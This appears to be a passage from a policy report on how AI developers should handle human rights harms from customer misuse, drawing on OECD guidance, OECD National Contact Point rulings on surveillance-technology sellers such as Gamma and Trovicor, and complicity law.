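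The OECD also recommends putting expectations about conduct into contracts, for example through an acceptable use policy, and making long-term contracts or future orders depend on how the customer behaves. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) is an example of a developer revising such terms in response to misuse, based on patterns it had seen over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. The update moved rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites from four parts of the policy into one section. The policy had already prohibited this activity, but state media outlets and propaganda offices had used Claude for it anyway. A contract term gives the developer clear grounds for acting against a customer, but the developer still has to detect the breach.

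The developer can also limit what the customer can do. The OECD's list of such limits includes output caps, filters, refusing certain users and prohibiting particular applications in particular contexts. For instance, a developer might let a police force summarise crime reports but block requests to compile profiles of named protesters. These limits differ somewhat from leverage in the usual sense, because they work even if the police don't intend to change their conduct. The OECD lists them under harms that a company causes or contributes to, and lists contracts and persuasion under harms it is linked to. A sensible developer would use both kinds of measure without waiting to settle which category it is in.

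Safety measures can also cause harm. BSR warns that they may restrict people's access to information, and that monitoring for misuse can conflict with privacy. It suggests asking, as human rights courts do, whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and whether it discriminates. Blocking every question about phone surveillance would fail this test, because it would also block journalists trying to protect themselves.

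If a customer misuses the model despite all this, the OECD suggests raising the matter with the responsible staff, then with senior management or the board, and agreeing a plan with deadlines for putting things right. The developer can threaten, publicly or privately, to stop serving the customer. It can also go to regulators or act together with other companies, provided it respects competition law. Competition law could be a real constraint, because rival developers that agree not to serve a customer may be accused of an unlawful boycott. Asking the local authorities to intervene may work against an abusive employer, but not when the authorities are the customer.

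Suspension is a quicker option, and the OECD recommends it for an AI system when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. It also recommends strict conditions for restarting a system that has proved capable of harm, including extensive testing, ideally with outsiders involved. This guidance is about whole systems, but the same approach would suit a single customer's account. The developer would decide in advance who may restore access and what evidence the customer must provide.

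After a sale, the developer's only remaining leverage may be to withhold updates, support or servers. But if it stops sending security updates to a police force, for example, the people whose records the force holds may end up less safe.

### When to end the relationship

The OECD treats leaving a business relationship as a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the company thinks they could not succeed, or the harm is too severe. Staying will often be better if the company can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it. The company should also consider how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship is, and what social, economic or environmental damage leaving might do. It should plan its exit and consult the people affected.

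The OECD adds that a customer may sometimes be unable to leave its supplier, because only a handful of companies make general-purpose models or advanced chips. In a misuse case, the developer is the supplier. It can usually find other customers, while the customer may struggle to replace a model it has built its product around. A leading developer therefore has unusually strong leverage, and would find it hard to argue that it had no choice but to continue supplying the customer.

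The harm that leaving would cause is a better argument for staying. Suppose an interior ministry uses a developer's AI under one contract to translate emergency calls and track protesters. Ending the contract would stop the developer's involvement in the tracking, but could also delay an ambulance. The developer could first try to cut off only the tracking. If it can't, it has to compare the harm of staying with the harm of leaving, and the repression may still be severe enough to justify leaving.

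A developer might also argue that the ministry would simply switch to a less scrupulous supplier. Any supplier could make this argument, just as any developer could when the fraudster had several models to choose from. It is more convincing if the developer has achieved something by staying, such as getting the ministry to accept new limits. The OECD expects a company that cannot leave to keep monitoring the relationship and revisit its decision when circumstances change. It also suggests that the company may benefit from publicly explaining why it stayed and how it is using its leverage.

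### Choosing among thousands of customers

Developers can't examine every customer this closely, so they have to start with the most significant risks. The OECD judges significance by likelihood and severity, and severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone. One of the OECD's examples of a grave harm is using AI to track the daily movements of a targeted group. A biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families is an example of a widespread harm. Exposing a journalist's source to a security service is an example of a harm that can't be undone.

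BSR understands the UN Guiding Principles as allowing companies to prioritise risks by severity, while the OECD also counts likelihood. The difference could affect a developer choosing between addressing frequent petty fraud and a remote chance that a security service will use its model to hunt dissidents. The OECD expects the developer to monitor both risks and have a process for responding to whichever it considers more significant at the time. Because this leaves the developer considerable discretion, the OECD also expects it to show a credible method and progress against targets with deadlines. Under both approaches, a company may address smaller risks later but still has to address them.

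For a general-purpose model, it will usually make more sense to sort customers by use than by size. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports an argument to this effect by Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. She was discussing AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and whose uses range from booking a haircut to probing government networks. She singled out policing and immigration enforcement because the most autonomous systems in those areas are often aimed at people with little power to resist. Under this approach, a developer would examine its few police customers closely before turning to its many retailers.

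Sorting customers by use can fail because they may lie about what they are doing. A fraudster who registers as a marketing firm, for example, is classed as low-risk. Developers therefore need to watch for suspicious patterns across all accounts, even if they study only some customers in depth. They also need to repeat their assessments because, as Yang notes, agents change as they accumulate memory, gain access to tools and are put to new uses.

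The OECD describes another shortcut, "control points". These are places in a supply chain where a few companies deal with many others and so have unusual visibility or leverage. In the classic case, a manufacturer checks a smelter's precautions instead of visiting every mine that supplies the smelter. The OECD says control points are generally also subject to regulation and audits, or soon will be. It suggests that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, may have many of these characteristics. A hospital buying an AI product could therefore ask whether the developer of the underlying model does proper due diligence, and take "some comfort" if it does.

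This works less well against misuse, because a check on the developer may show that the model has good safeguards but not what a particular customer is doing with it. Developers could apply the same idea downstream by concentrating on the cloud resellers and large contractors through which many customers reach their models. These companies have the many relationships that the OECD describes. But regulators may not audit how they screen their customers, so a developer that relied on them would have to do some of that auditing itself.

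### Remedy for someone with no contract

The OECD extends remedy to everyone affected by a harm that a company caused or contributed to. This can include people who never agreed to the developer's terms and may not know that the developer exists, such as the journalist whose sources a security service traced. The aim is to restore those affected, as far as possible, to the situation they would be in if the harm had not occurred.

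The OECD lists five forms of remedy, which may be combined. Restitution would mean undoing the exposure, which is impossible once the security service has acted on the names. Compensation could cover lost earnings or the cost of moving somewhere safer, and rehabilitation could include medical care or legal help. "Satisfaction" covers acknowledgements and apologies. Guarantees of non-repetition could include changing the company's policies or terminating the system. Developers already do some of this when they strengthen safeguards after an incident, which protects future targets but does not help the journalist.

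A developer may also hold evidence that is more useful to the journalist than money. It could preserve the relevant records, confirm what happened and, where the law allows, tell the journalist. That would make it easier for the journalist to bring a claim against the security service. The developer has to be careful, because a notice sent to the wrong address could put the journalist in more danger, and the records may contain other people's private data. It may not be able to identify the victims if the contractor's requests contained only phone numbers.

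Without such help, many victims won't get as far as making a complaint. Yang reports that people harmed by AI agents may struggle to identify, document or contest the harm, which undermines their right to remedy. The Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation that works on technology, privacy and free expression, calls on companies in *Company one pagers on AI* to provide accessible ways for "affected users or rightsholders" to raise human rights concerns and have them resolved. "Rightsholders" would include people who have never used the product. An ordinary form for reporting abuse lets people raise a concern, but it might get an account closed without resolving anything for the person harmed.

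People outside the company can also go to court or to the National Contact Points described earlier. They can complain to the UN as well, through the Human Rights Council's special procedures, independent experts who can take up allegations with governments and companies but can't order compensation. In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026) describe a complaint they filed there about OpenAI's contribution to climate change. Their complaint isn't about misuse, but it shows that people can raise an AI developer's conduct with the UN without a contract with the company.

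If the developer was only linked to the harm, its pressure to provide remedy will work better on some customers than on others. An employer that wants to keep its access to a model might agree to compensate a worker it spied on, but a security service may deny that the surveillance took place.

### What developers have published

On 5 May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military uses of generative AI. OpenAI (2026) replied a week later, describing its usage policies, its standards for model behavior, and three red lines in its agreement with the US Department of War. The red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says human rights are among the principles it builds into its models, but it does not mention the UN Guiding Principles, a human rights impact assessment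 or a way for outsiders to complain. This does not prove that OpenAI has none of them, since Amnesty had asked about military uses, but a letter about its human rights policies would have been a natural place to include them.

OpenAI writes that if it finds use that breaks the agreement, it will work with the Department "to remediate". In context, this seems to mean correcting the breach. It is not a promise of remedy for the people harmed, which is what Principle 22 concerns.

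In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says that respect for human rights will help guide its choice of partners, and that it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership. It wants government oversight officials to be able to supervise high-risk uses, with audit logs or automatic detection of misuse where the risk warrants them. These are useful forms of leverage, but the principles do not include a complaints process for the people on whom a government uses the model. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January serves a different purpose, which is to protect employees who report problems.

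Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) was published with OpenAI's reply attached, but Anthropic had not yet answered Amnesty. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, had already urged Anthropic to adopt a public human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles and build it into the company's governance. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), which IHRB published in March, praised the company's resistance to Pentagon demands but objected that it often presented its ethics as the values of its leaders.

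Anthropic's other commitments mostly come from AI safety. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five main themes: technical safety, safety practices backed by law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. Human rights are relevant to several of these themes but are not one of them. BSR noted in 2025 that Anthropic had used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to shape Claude's values in training. That may make the model less likely to help with abuse, but it does not commit the company to do anything when the model does help.

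Some older technology companies had human rights policies before they sold generative AI. Meta adopted one based on the UN Guiding Principles in 2021, and BSR has assessed the human rights impact of Meta's plan to expand end-to-end encryption. That assessment covered private messaging, so it is of little use for judging how people might misuse Meta's AI models. *AI must not ignore human rights*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, says that most technology companies have not explicitly endorsed these responsibilities for AI.

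### Criticism of the OECD's guidance

Civil society groups had hoped the OECD's 2026 guidance would push companies harder. OECD Watch, a network of such groups that took part in the negotiations, is disappointed that the OECD did not list and give examples of the wide range of harms AI can do. It also criticises the OECD for not identifying governments as users of AI and, in repressive regimes, as potential misusers. This is slightly unfair, because the OECD lists intelligence agencies among the users to consider and warns companies against helping to repress peaceful protest. But none of its worked examples of the three categories has a government as the customer, even though such cases are among the most serious and the hardest to classify.

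OECD Watch's third complaint is that the OECD only hints at what other AI standards lack, particularly on remedy. The OECD's own tables support this. For each stage of due diligence, they list the matching provisions in other laws and standards. The table for preventing and stopping harm has 17 entries, while the one for remedy has seven. The Hiroshima code appears in the first table but not the second. Developers could therefore follow that code carefully without working out what they would do for a victim. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) attributes this gap to treating AI risk as a technical problem, which favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedy.

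The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia, objects to the whole approach. Linis-Dinco argues in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that calling violations "risks" turns them into probabilities that companies can manage or even accept. This worry has some basis, because the OECD advises companies to set "risk-tolerance thresholds" and to consider an AI system's benefits when choosing how to reduce its harms. BSR, a business-friendly organization, says that risk tolerance and offsetting harms against benefits are unacceptable where human rights are concerned. The OECD may only mean that thresholds should trigger closer checks, but a company could easily use them to justify doing nothing about harms that fall below them.

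Linis-Dinco also objects to how often the OECD only asks companies to "consider" something when states use technology against dissidents. Where companies cannot respect human rights, the OECD advises them to "consider not entering or withdrawing". She wants binding laws instead of voluntary standards. Guidance cannot create binding laws, but the OECD could have written that companies should stay out of such places unless they can show how they would prevent abuse.

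*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, argues for the OECD's approach on the grounds that AI needs public trust and that companies face a growing number of overlapping frameworks that define risk management differently. The OECD therefore offers one method, backed by governments, that covers the whole industry and shows how its steps relate to other rules. The wording is flexible partly because the same text has to suit data suppliers, model developers and the banks that use their products. OECD Watch also values the guidance, especially its attention to consulting affected people, and encourages campaigners to cite it in complaints.

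The paper also argues that responsible companies gain a competitive edge because investors and customers will trust them. Linis-Dinco takes the OECD's similar language about commercial success as a sign of whose interests the OECD puts first. The competitive-edge argument is weakest for the most serious misuse. A security service that wants to track journalists won't pay extra for a developer that might stop it, and the journalists are not the developer's customers.

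## How OECD National Contact Points have ruled on misused products

Campaigners have filed complaints with National Contact Points (NCPs) under the OECD Guidelines against several companies that supplied surveillance tools to security services. These complaints are the closest thing to precedents for the misuse of AI models, because in each of them a customer allegedly did the harm with something the company supplied. To decide one fully, an NCP would have to determine whether the supplier contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. No NCP made that determination in six complaints about surveillance and telecommunications from 2013 and 2014.

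### Gamma's spyware and the activists in Bahrain

Gamma International UK belonged to a British-German group that sold FinFisher, a program that lets its operator spy on someone through their computer. On 1 February 2013, Privacy International, a campaign group, and four other organisations complained to the UK NCP. They alleged that Gamma had supplied FinFisher to Bahrain, whose government used it against activists. Privacy International (2015) names three of them, Ala'a Shehabi, Husain Abdulla and Shehab Hashem, and dates the alleged sale to as early as 2009.

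The initial assessment by the UK National Contact Point (2013) sets out the complaint. The Bahraini authorities had allegedly recorded the conversations, correspondence and address books of people involved in pro-democracy work. These people had broken no Bahraini law, but the security forces detained them and tortured some. The complainants said Gamma knew or should have known that Bahrain was likely to misuse the product, and that it had no adequate human rights policy. They also said FinFisher needed regular updates to get past new defences from computer security companies, so Gamma could have made it useless by withholding updates but had kept supplying them.

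In the standards' terms, the complainants were arguing that Gamma had leverage after the sale and didn't use it. They cited the provisions on causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, without committing to one category.

The complainants' best evidence was the malware. Activists reported receiving it in April and May 2012. One recipient belonged to an organisation behind the complaint, and a colleague there analysed the malware. The NCP accepted that it had features similar to those Gamma advertised and was linked to trade names and websites registered to Gamma. The analysts thought it was still active and that its server was receiving updates, probably from Gamma. The complainants also submitted statements from detainees and the findings of an independent commission of inquiry in Bahrain, which in the NCP's view supported the claim that Gamma would have known the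 risks.

Neither side produced direct evidence of a sale. Gamma said it supplied the product only to the police and security forces of sovereign states, under contracts that required it to keep their identities confidential. It would neither confirm nor deny that Bahrain was a customer. The managing director of another company in the group had told journalists that it had not sold the product to Bahrain, and that the activists might have received a stolen copy of a demonstration version.

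Gamma also argued that some of what the complainants wanted was impractical. It said it would not supply FinFisher where it believed the customer would use it to repress civil rights, but it could not refuse every country whose record had been criticised, and the British government itself cooperated with such countries on crime and security. Gamma also said it could not build in a remote shutdown, because no customer would buy a system that had one. AI developers would struggle to make the argument about remote shutdown, because customers readily buy access to hosted models that the developer can cut off.

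In June 2013 the NCP accepted the complaint. It reasoned that the evidence suggested someone may have used Gamma's product against Bahraini activists, which was enough to justify examining the company's due diligence. It wrote that there might be a relationship between Gamma and the harm, but that its nature was unclear and Gamma had offered nothing to clarify it. The NCP therefore did not rule out any category of involvement at this stage, including the most serious.

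Mediation came next and achieved very little. OECD Watch recounts that the two sides met once, without an agreed agenda. Gamma sent an outside lawyer who had no authority to make decisions and did not know the technical issues. The complainants wanted to discuss the substance, but the lawyer wanted only to set further dates. This outcome was not typical of the period, as the OECD's annual report (2014) describes a record number of agreements reached with NCPs' help in the year to June 2014. But a company that won't name its customers has little to negotiate about when the complaint concerns one of them.

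### What the NCP found, and what it left out

The NCP's final statement is dated December 2014 and became public in February 2015. According to Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)*, the NCP found Gamma's conduct inconsistent with seven provisions of the Guidelines:

- respecting human rights (Chapter II, paragraph 2, and Chapter IV, paragraph 1);
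- carrying out due diligence (Chapter II, paragraph 10, and Chapter IV, paragraph 5);
- having a policy commitment to human rights (Chapter IV, paragraph 4);
- encouraging business partners to behave responsibly (Chapter II, paragraph 13);
- providing remedy or cooperating in it (Chapter IV, paragraph 6).

The complaint also cited the four provisions of the 2011 Guidelines that contain the three categories (Chapter II, paragraphs 11 and 12, and Chapter IV, paragraphs 2 and 3). The NCP did not find Gamma in breach of any of these. It could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, and Privacy International says this is why the NCP did not condemn the company for failing to prevent or reduce the harm.

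The NCP criticised how Gamma ran its business without deciding whether that business had harmed the three activists. This was a defensible way to handle missing proof, because a company that sells intrusive software to security services needs a human rights policy whether or not Bahrain is a customer. Gamma had submitted only a draft policy, which it wasn't convinced it could implement. The NCP could establish this from Gamma's own statements.

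The finding on remedy is harder to explain, since that duty depends on a company identifying that it caused or contributed to harm. Gamma had not done so, and the NCP had not found that it contributed. Privacy International's account suggests that the NCP was thinking of Gamma's conduct during the complaint, since it criticised the company for not cooperating in legitimate remedy processes. Citizen Lab's *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation* (2015), by a research group that had studied FinFisher, reports that the NCP accused Gamma's lawyer of having "raised obstacles" and considered this a lack of good faith. If that was the reasoning, it goes beyond the provision's wording, but it gives companies less reason to avoid examining their own role.

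The NCP recommended that Gamma take account of international evidence and government advice when deciding on sales, not just sanctions lists. It also recommended that Gamma join industry schemes for good practice, communicate more openly, and cooperate with official remedy processes used by victims where it identified that customers "may have" misused its products. This last recommendation is broader than the duty in the Guidelines, because it would apply even if Gamma were only linked to the misuse. Victims could therefore ask the company for help without first showing that it had caused or contributed to the harm.

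As far as the UK National Contact Point (NCP) could tell, Gamma followed none of its recommendations. The NCP asked both sides for an update in November 2015, but Gamma did not reply, according to the NCP's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016). Gamma had stopped actively trading in 2013, but it still existed, and the NCP had also invited the wider group to note the recommendations. The NCP concluded that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)". It added that other companies selling security technology accepted that good practice was possible, so Gamma had chosen not to engage.

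By then there was better evidence of a sale. In August 2014 Bahrain Watch, one of the complainants, had reported on data leaked from Gamma that appeared to show it communicating with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The NCP had already drafted its final statement but did not issue it for another four months. In its follow-up, the NCP mentioned the leak but did not reconsider whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain.

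That is disappointing, because the missing fact had prevented a decision on the categories. If the leaked messages were genuine, the NCP could have asked what Gamma knew about Bahrain when it made the sale and what it did as the crackdown of 2011 unfolded. The NCP would also have had to consider timing, because it applied the human rights provisions only to conduct from 1 September 2011 and to unresolved risks that a company knew about on that date. A sale in 2009 would not have been enough by itself, but updates or support in 2012 could have been, on the reasoning that each new delivery is a new decision.

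### The same complaint against Trovicor in Germany

On the day they complained about Gamma, the same five organisations filed a similar complaint with the German NCP about Trovicor, a Munich company that was once a business unit of Siemens. While FinFisher infected individual devices, Trovicor's technology let security agencies intercept, record and analyse telephone and internet traffic in bulk. The complainants alleged that Trovicor had maintained such a system for Bahrain and so helped the authorities identify, detain and torture dissidents.

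One of the dissidents was Abdul Ghani Al Khanjar, a school administrator and human rights activist. Privacy International's *German OECD NCP unwilling to investigate role of German company* describes how interrogators read him transcripts of his text messages and phone calls while torturing him in 2010. Bloomberg had reported that Siemens sold the technology used to produce the transcripts, and that Nokia Siemens Networks and later Trovicor maintained it. A spokesperson for Nokia Siemens Networks, Trovicor's predecessor, confirmed the maintenance work, and Trovicor never denied it.

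In some ways this evidence was stronger than the evidence against Gamma, since a Trovicor spokesperson had confirmed business with Bahrain. The German NCP nevertheless decided that the evidence was insufficient to show Trovicor's involvement there in 2011. In November 2013 the NCP offered to mediate, but only on Trovicor's general risk management. The complainants appealed without success, and on 30 January 2014 they refused to take part. The NCP closed the case that May.

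The complainants' main objection was to the standard of proof. In a Privacy International press release, *German OECD National Contact Point unwilling to investigate role of German company*, Miriam Saage-Maaß of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) called it unreasonable to expect victims to supply "the complete chain of evidence" in such a secretive industry. ECCHR was one of the complainants, but it could cite the German office's own rules. As ECCHR's *Die OECD-Verfahren zu Überwachungstechnologie gegen Gamma und Trovicor* (2015) notes, these required only that allegations be credible and excluded the strict burden of proof used in court.

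The ECCHR also compares how openly the two offices worked. The UK NCP passed each side's submissions to the other and published its decision to accept the case, although it missed its own deadlines. The German NCP didn't tell the complainants that Trovicor had replied until they asked, and at first refused to show them the reply. It later let them see it, but it never published its decision on which parts of the complaint to accept.

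It is less clear that the complainants were right to walk out. They argued that discussing Trovicor's policies in the abstract would be pointless while its work in Bahrain was excluded. But the UK office's findings against Gamma were mostly about policies and due diligence, which the German office was willing to discuss. If the complainants had stayed, they might have obtained something similar.

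In its final statement, the German NCP neither identified a breach nor made recommendations, even on the part of the complaint it had accepted. According to the ECCHR, the office explained that the procedure was voluntary and aimed only at mediation. But its rules at the time did provide for recommendations where a company would not acknowledge a breach or promise to change. The UK and German offices therefore seem to have disagreed about their role as well as the evidence. The UK office thought it should assess the company's conduct if mediation failed, while the German office saw little left to do.

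For an AI developer, the country handling the complaint could therefore matter more than whether the developer caused, contributed to or was linked to the harm. Two suppliers accused of helping the same government in the same period were treated very differently, and neither result depended on a judgement about whether the supplier had contributed to the harm.

### Mass interception and the telecoms companies

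In November 2013 a privacy organisation complained to the UK National Contact Point (NCP) about six telecommunications companies. Press reports had implicated them in giving British security services access to undersea fibre-optic cables, which carry much of the world's phone and internet traffic. The complainant argued that the companies had done more than the law required and so had knowingly *contributed* to violations of privacy. The NCP's statement, issued the following July, names neither the complainant nor the companies (UK National Contact Point, 2014).

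None of the six companies denied owning, operating or controlling cables. They did not say whether they had received interception warrants, and several explained that disclosing this could be a crime. One pointed out that refusing to carry out a warrant was also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Others described how they checked official requests before complying. Several said the dispute belonged before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies and where the complainant was already challenging the government.

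The NCP rejected the complaint. It thought the complainant had a strong case that mass interception can infringe privacy, and it did not require the complainant to identify particular victims. But the link to these six companies rested on a single press report about an internal document, apparently from 2009 and reportedly written by the security services. The newspaper had seen the document, but nobody involved in the complaint could obtain it, and none of the companies appeared to have been a party to it.

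The office treated silence differently here than in the Gamma case. When it decided to leave every category open for Gamma, it noted that the company had not explained its relationship with Bahrain. With the telecoms companies, it held that the absence of a denial proved nothing, because they had legitimate worries about breaking the law. The distinction is reasonable, since Gamma could have refused the confidentiality terms in its contracts or negotiated exceptions, while the telecoms companies had no choice about a criminal statute. The result is still uncomfortable, because the government whose surveillance was at issue had also made the law that kept its suppliers quiet.

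The office also refused to examine the six companies' due diligence separately. In the Gamma case it had been able to criticise due diligence without proof of a sale. This time it reasoned that the complainant had raised due diligence only in connection with the specific allegations, and that widening the case would be unfair to companies that had not had the chance to respond. Future complainants should therefore make the lack of proper checks a separate complaint, with its own evidence, so that it can proceed even if they cannot prove the sale.

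The complainant asked the NCP's Steering Board, which reviews only procedure, to review how the NCP had applied its criteria. The NCP recommended refusing the request because it found no procedural error. Three board members had to object to stop the refusal, and only one did.

### BT and the cable to Djibouti

Reprieve, a human rights organisation, filed three complaints against British Telecommunications (BT). In the first, it argued that a communications cable between American military facilities in Britain and Djibouti *linked* BT to the human rights impacts of US military operations in Yemen, including drone strikes. According to the OECD's summary, the UK NCP decided in October 2013 that the allegations were not "material and substantiated" regarding BT's obligations. Truthout's *UK Government Urged to Act on Fresh Evidence of BT Drones Link* reports that the NCP said it had no duty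 to "conduct research or interrogate" the company.

Reprieve then presented more evidence. According to OECD Watch, journalists had helped to uncover signs that BT built the line knowing that it would use military network routers and a particular encryption device, installed to meet US National Security Agency requirements. Customising a product can count towards contribution. A secure line is not in itself a weapon, and armed forces need one for many lawful purposes, but the new evidence suggested that BT had done more than sell bandwidth to a customer that was fighting a war.

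Reprieve filed the new complaint in August 2014. OECD's *Telecommunications service supplied to US defence agency* records that the NCP turned it down in January 2015, so evidence that a supplier had adapted its product to a military customer's needs was not enough to get a full examination. OECD's *Telecommunications service supplied in co-operation with intelligence agencies* separately lists another complaint that Reprieve filed and lost on the same dates.

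### What the six results add up to

| Complaint | Did the NCP accept it? | Finding on contribution or linkage | Finding on due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma: spyware in Bahrain | Yes | None, because the NCP could not verify a sale | Inconsistent with the Guidelines |
| Trovicor: interception in Bahrain | Only on general risk management | None | None |
| Six telecoms companies: UK mass interception | No | None | None |
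| BT: military cable, first complaint | No | None | None |
| BT: military cable, second complaint | No | None | None |
| BT: cooperation with intelligence agencies | No | None | None |

Five of these six complaints went to the UK office within two years, so we can't infer from them how often NCPs in general find contribution or linkage. The UK office has also handled complaints about very different products and services, including two by Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights about the security company G4S and the digger manufacturer JCB. But the six are the cases most like an AI developer's. Whether they failed or partly succeeded depended on what the complainants could prove about the company's connection to the harm, not on the distinction between contributing to the harm and being linked to it.

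The categories are still useful, but an NCP cannot apply them to a company without knowing whether it was involved, and a court would have the same difficulty. The results show that findings about due diligence are easier to obtain. A complainant can prove that a company has no human rights policy by asking to see one, whereas proving contribution means finding out what the company sold, to whom, and what it knew at the time.

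A finding on due diligence helps the victims much less, though, because it creates no duty to provide a remedy. The three Bahraini activists could cite an official finding that Gamma had behaved badly, but the NCP had not established that Gamma owed them anything. The finding might have protected other people if it had led Gamma to change its practices, but the company stayed silent in 2015 and gave no sign that it had done so.

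This also gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet. Gamma's refusal to name its customers drew harsh criticism of its good faith, but it also prevented a finding that the company had contributed to the activists' treatment. If Gamma had admitted the sale, it would have faced harder questions about what it knew about Bahrain and a possible duty to compensate people. NCPs could reduce this incentive by presuming the worst when a company withholds information it is legally free to give. That would be harsh on a supplier with an innocent reason for its silence, so the company should first be able to show the NCP its records in confidence.

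Privacy International wanted more active investigation, which it believed would "have quickly confirmed the transaction" with Bahrain. That may be optimistic, given how few staff and powers the NCPs had. The OECD's figures show that in 2014 the UK NCP had three staff members, the German one had one full-time and two part-time, and the American one had one full-time. None of the three could search a company's files. The UK NCP was in the same ministry as officials who dealt with export licences, but it could not see details of the customs authority's investigations. The OECD noted that NCPs had received three complaints about due diligence in the security sector that year, all involving sensitive information.

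Even an NCP with three staff and no court powers can put written questions to the company, ask other ministries what they are allowed to share, and reopen a finding when a leak supplies the missing fact.

### Why there may be no AI case yet

There is no well-known NCP case about the misuse of an AI model. The UK NCP's online list of cases, last updated in March 2026, names no AI developer, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Some entries leave the company unnamed, and a complaint can remain unpublished for months. In the case about the six telecoms companies, the NCP withheld its decision until the review ended, almost a year after the complaint was filed. Someone may therefore have filed a complaint about an AI model in 2026 that is not yet public.

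The lack of sanctions seems an inadequate explanation, because it has not stopped people from complaining about other industries. The UK list has recently grown to include cases about British Airways, McDonald's, Barclays, HSBC and Standard Chartered. The Gamma case could still discourage complainants, since it took two years and ended in a critical statement that the company ignored. But the leading AI developers, like the companies on the UK list, have well-known brands to protect. A critical statement would probably worry them more than it worried Gamma, which sold only to governments and had stopped trading.

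The home country's NCP may matter more. Most of the leading Western developers are American, so a complaint about them would usually go to the American NCP, which had one full-time employee in 2014. A developer with a London office might also face a complaint at the UK's NCP. Despite its small staff, the American NCP received six new complaints in the year to June 2014, as many as the UK's and more than any other.

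Evidence is probably a bigger obstacle. The Bahraini activists received FinFisher on their devices, so a specialist could take the malware apart and compare it with Gamma's advertising. If a security service uses a language model to sort someone's phone records, that person receives nothing to examine. A victim of fraud might keep the messages, but well-written text seldom reveals which company's model wrote it. The best proof would be the developer's logs, which the victim cannot see.

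Developers' reports on misuse could change this. A complaint about the surveillance system in Mali would start with Anthropic's own disclosure that the consultant used Claude, whereas the Gamma complainants never got such confirmation from the company. The NCP could then turn to the questions that separate contribution from linkage, though it would need Anthropic's cooperation to answer most of them. A developer that publishes its misuse cases is easier to complain about than a competitor that says nothing. To avoid penalising disclosure, an NCP should count it in the developer's favour, much as the UK office counted Gamma's silence against the company.

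## What courts and export controls have demanded of surveillance technology sellers

An NCP can only ask a company for its records, but a court can order the company to produce them, pay damages or stop what it is doing. Export authorities can block a sale. Both have dealt with companies much like Gamma and Trovicor. Courts have mostly asked whether the seller was an accomplice to its customer's crime, while export authorities look at what the product is for and what the buyer intends to do with it. Neither decides cases by asking whether the seller contributed to the harm or was only linked to it.

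### Act, knowledge and purpose

Anyone who helps another person commit a crime may be liable as an accomplice. Lawyers call this complicity or aiding and abetting. Liability depends on what the helper did and what the helper knew or wanted.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied this test to a technology company in unusual detail in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). The claimants practised Falun Gong, a religion that China banned in 1999, and said the American network company Cisco had helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them or their relatives. The US Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2026 because it thought courts had no power to create such claims. It did not reconsider what makes someone an accomplice, so the Ninth Circuit's survey of earlier cases is still useful, though it no longer binds any court.

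International tribunals convict someone of aiding a crime only if their help had a substantial effect on it. Judges assess all of the help together, and ordinary help can count. The tribunal that convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, counted the satellite phones and radio operators he gave armed groups in Sierra Leone as well as the weapons. The Ninth Circuit rejected Cisco's argument that the help must be "specifically directed" at the crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had required this in 2013 but rejected it less than a year later.

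American federal appeals courts disagree about what state of mind makes a helper liable. The Ninth Circuit thought it was enough for the helper to know that its help would assist the crime. The Second and Fourth Circuits require the helper to have acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Two trials after the Second World War show how much knowledge can matter. A British court convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy, who had sold poison gas to the SS knowing that it would kill people. In the other, judges acquitted sellers of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew what the buyers were using it for.

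French criminal law also requires knowledge, defining an accomplice as someone who knowingly gives help that makes a crime easier to prepare or commit. France's highest criminal court applied this definition in 2021 to the cement company Lafarge, which had allegedly paid Islamic State to keep a factory in Syria running. The court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the perpetrators' aims, and that a commercial motive is no excuse.

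| Test | What the company must have done | What it must have known or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to harm, under the OECD Guidelines | Produced the harm with others, or substantially facilitated or incentivised it | No fixed requirement, but what it could or should have known counts |
| Complicity, in French criminal law | Helped in a way that made the crime easier to prepare or commit | Knew that it was helping with the crime |
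| Aiding and abetting, in the Ninth Circuit's view | Given help with a substantial effect on the crime | Knew that it was helping with the crime |
| Aiding and abetting, in the Second and Fourth Circuits' view | Given help with a substantial effect on the crime | Meant to facilitate the crime |

Suppose a police force uses an AI model to list protesters, whom its officers then torture. A developer that tailored the model because it wanted the protesters suppressed had the purpose that the Second and Fourth Circuits require. A developer that knew about the torture but only wanted the fee could still be an accomplice in France. A developer that didn't know, because it never read the news or asked what the lists were for, was careless but not an accomplice. It may still have contributed to the torture under the OECD's test, because it should have known.

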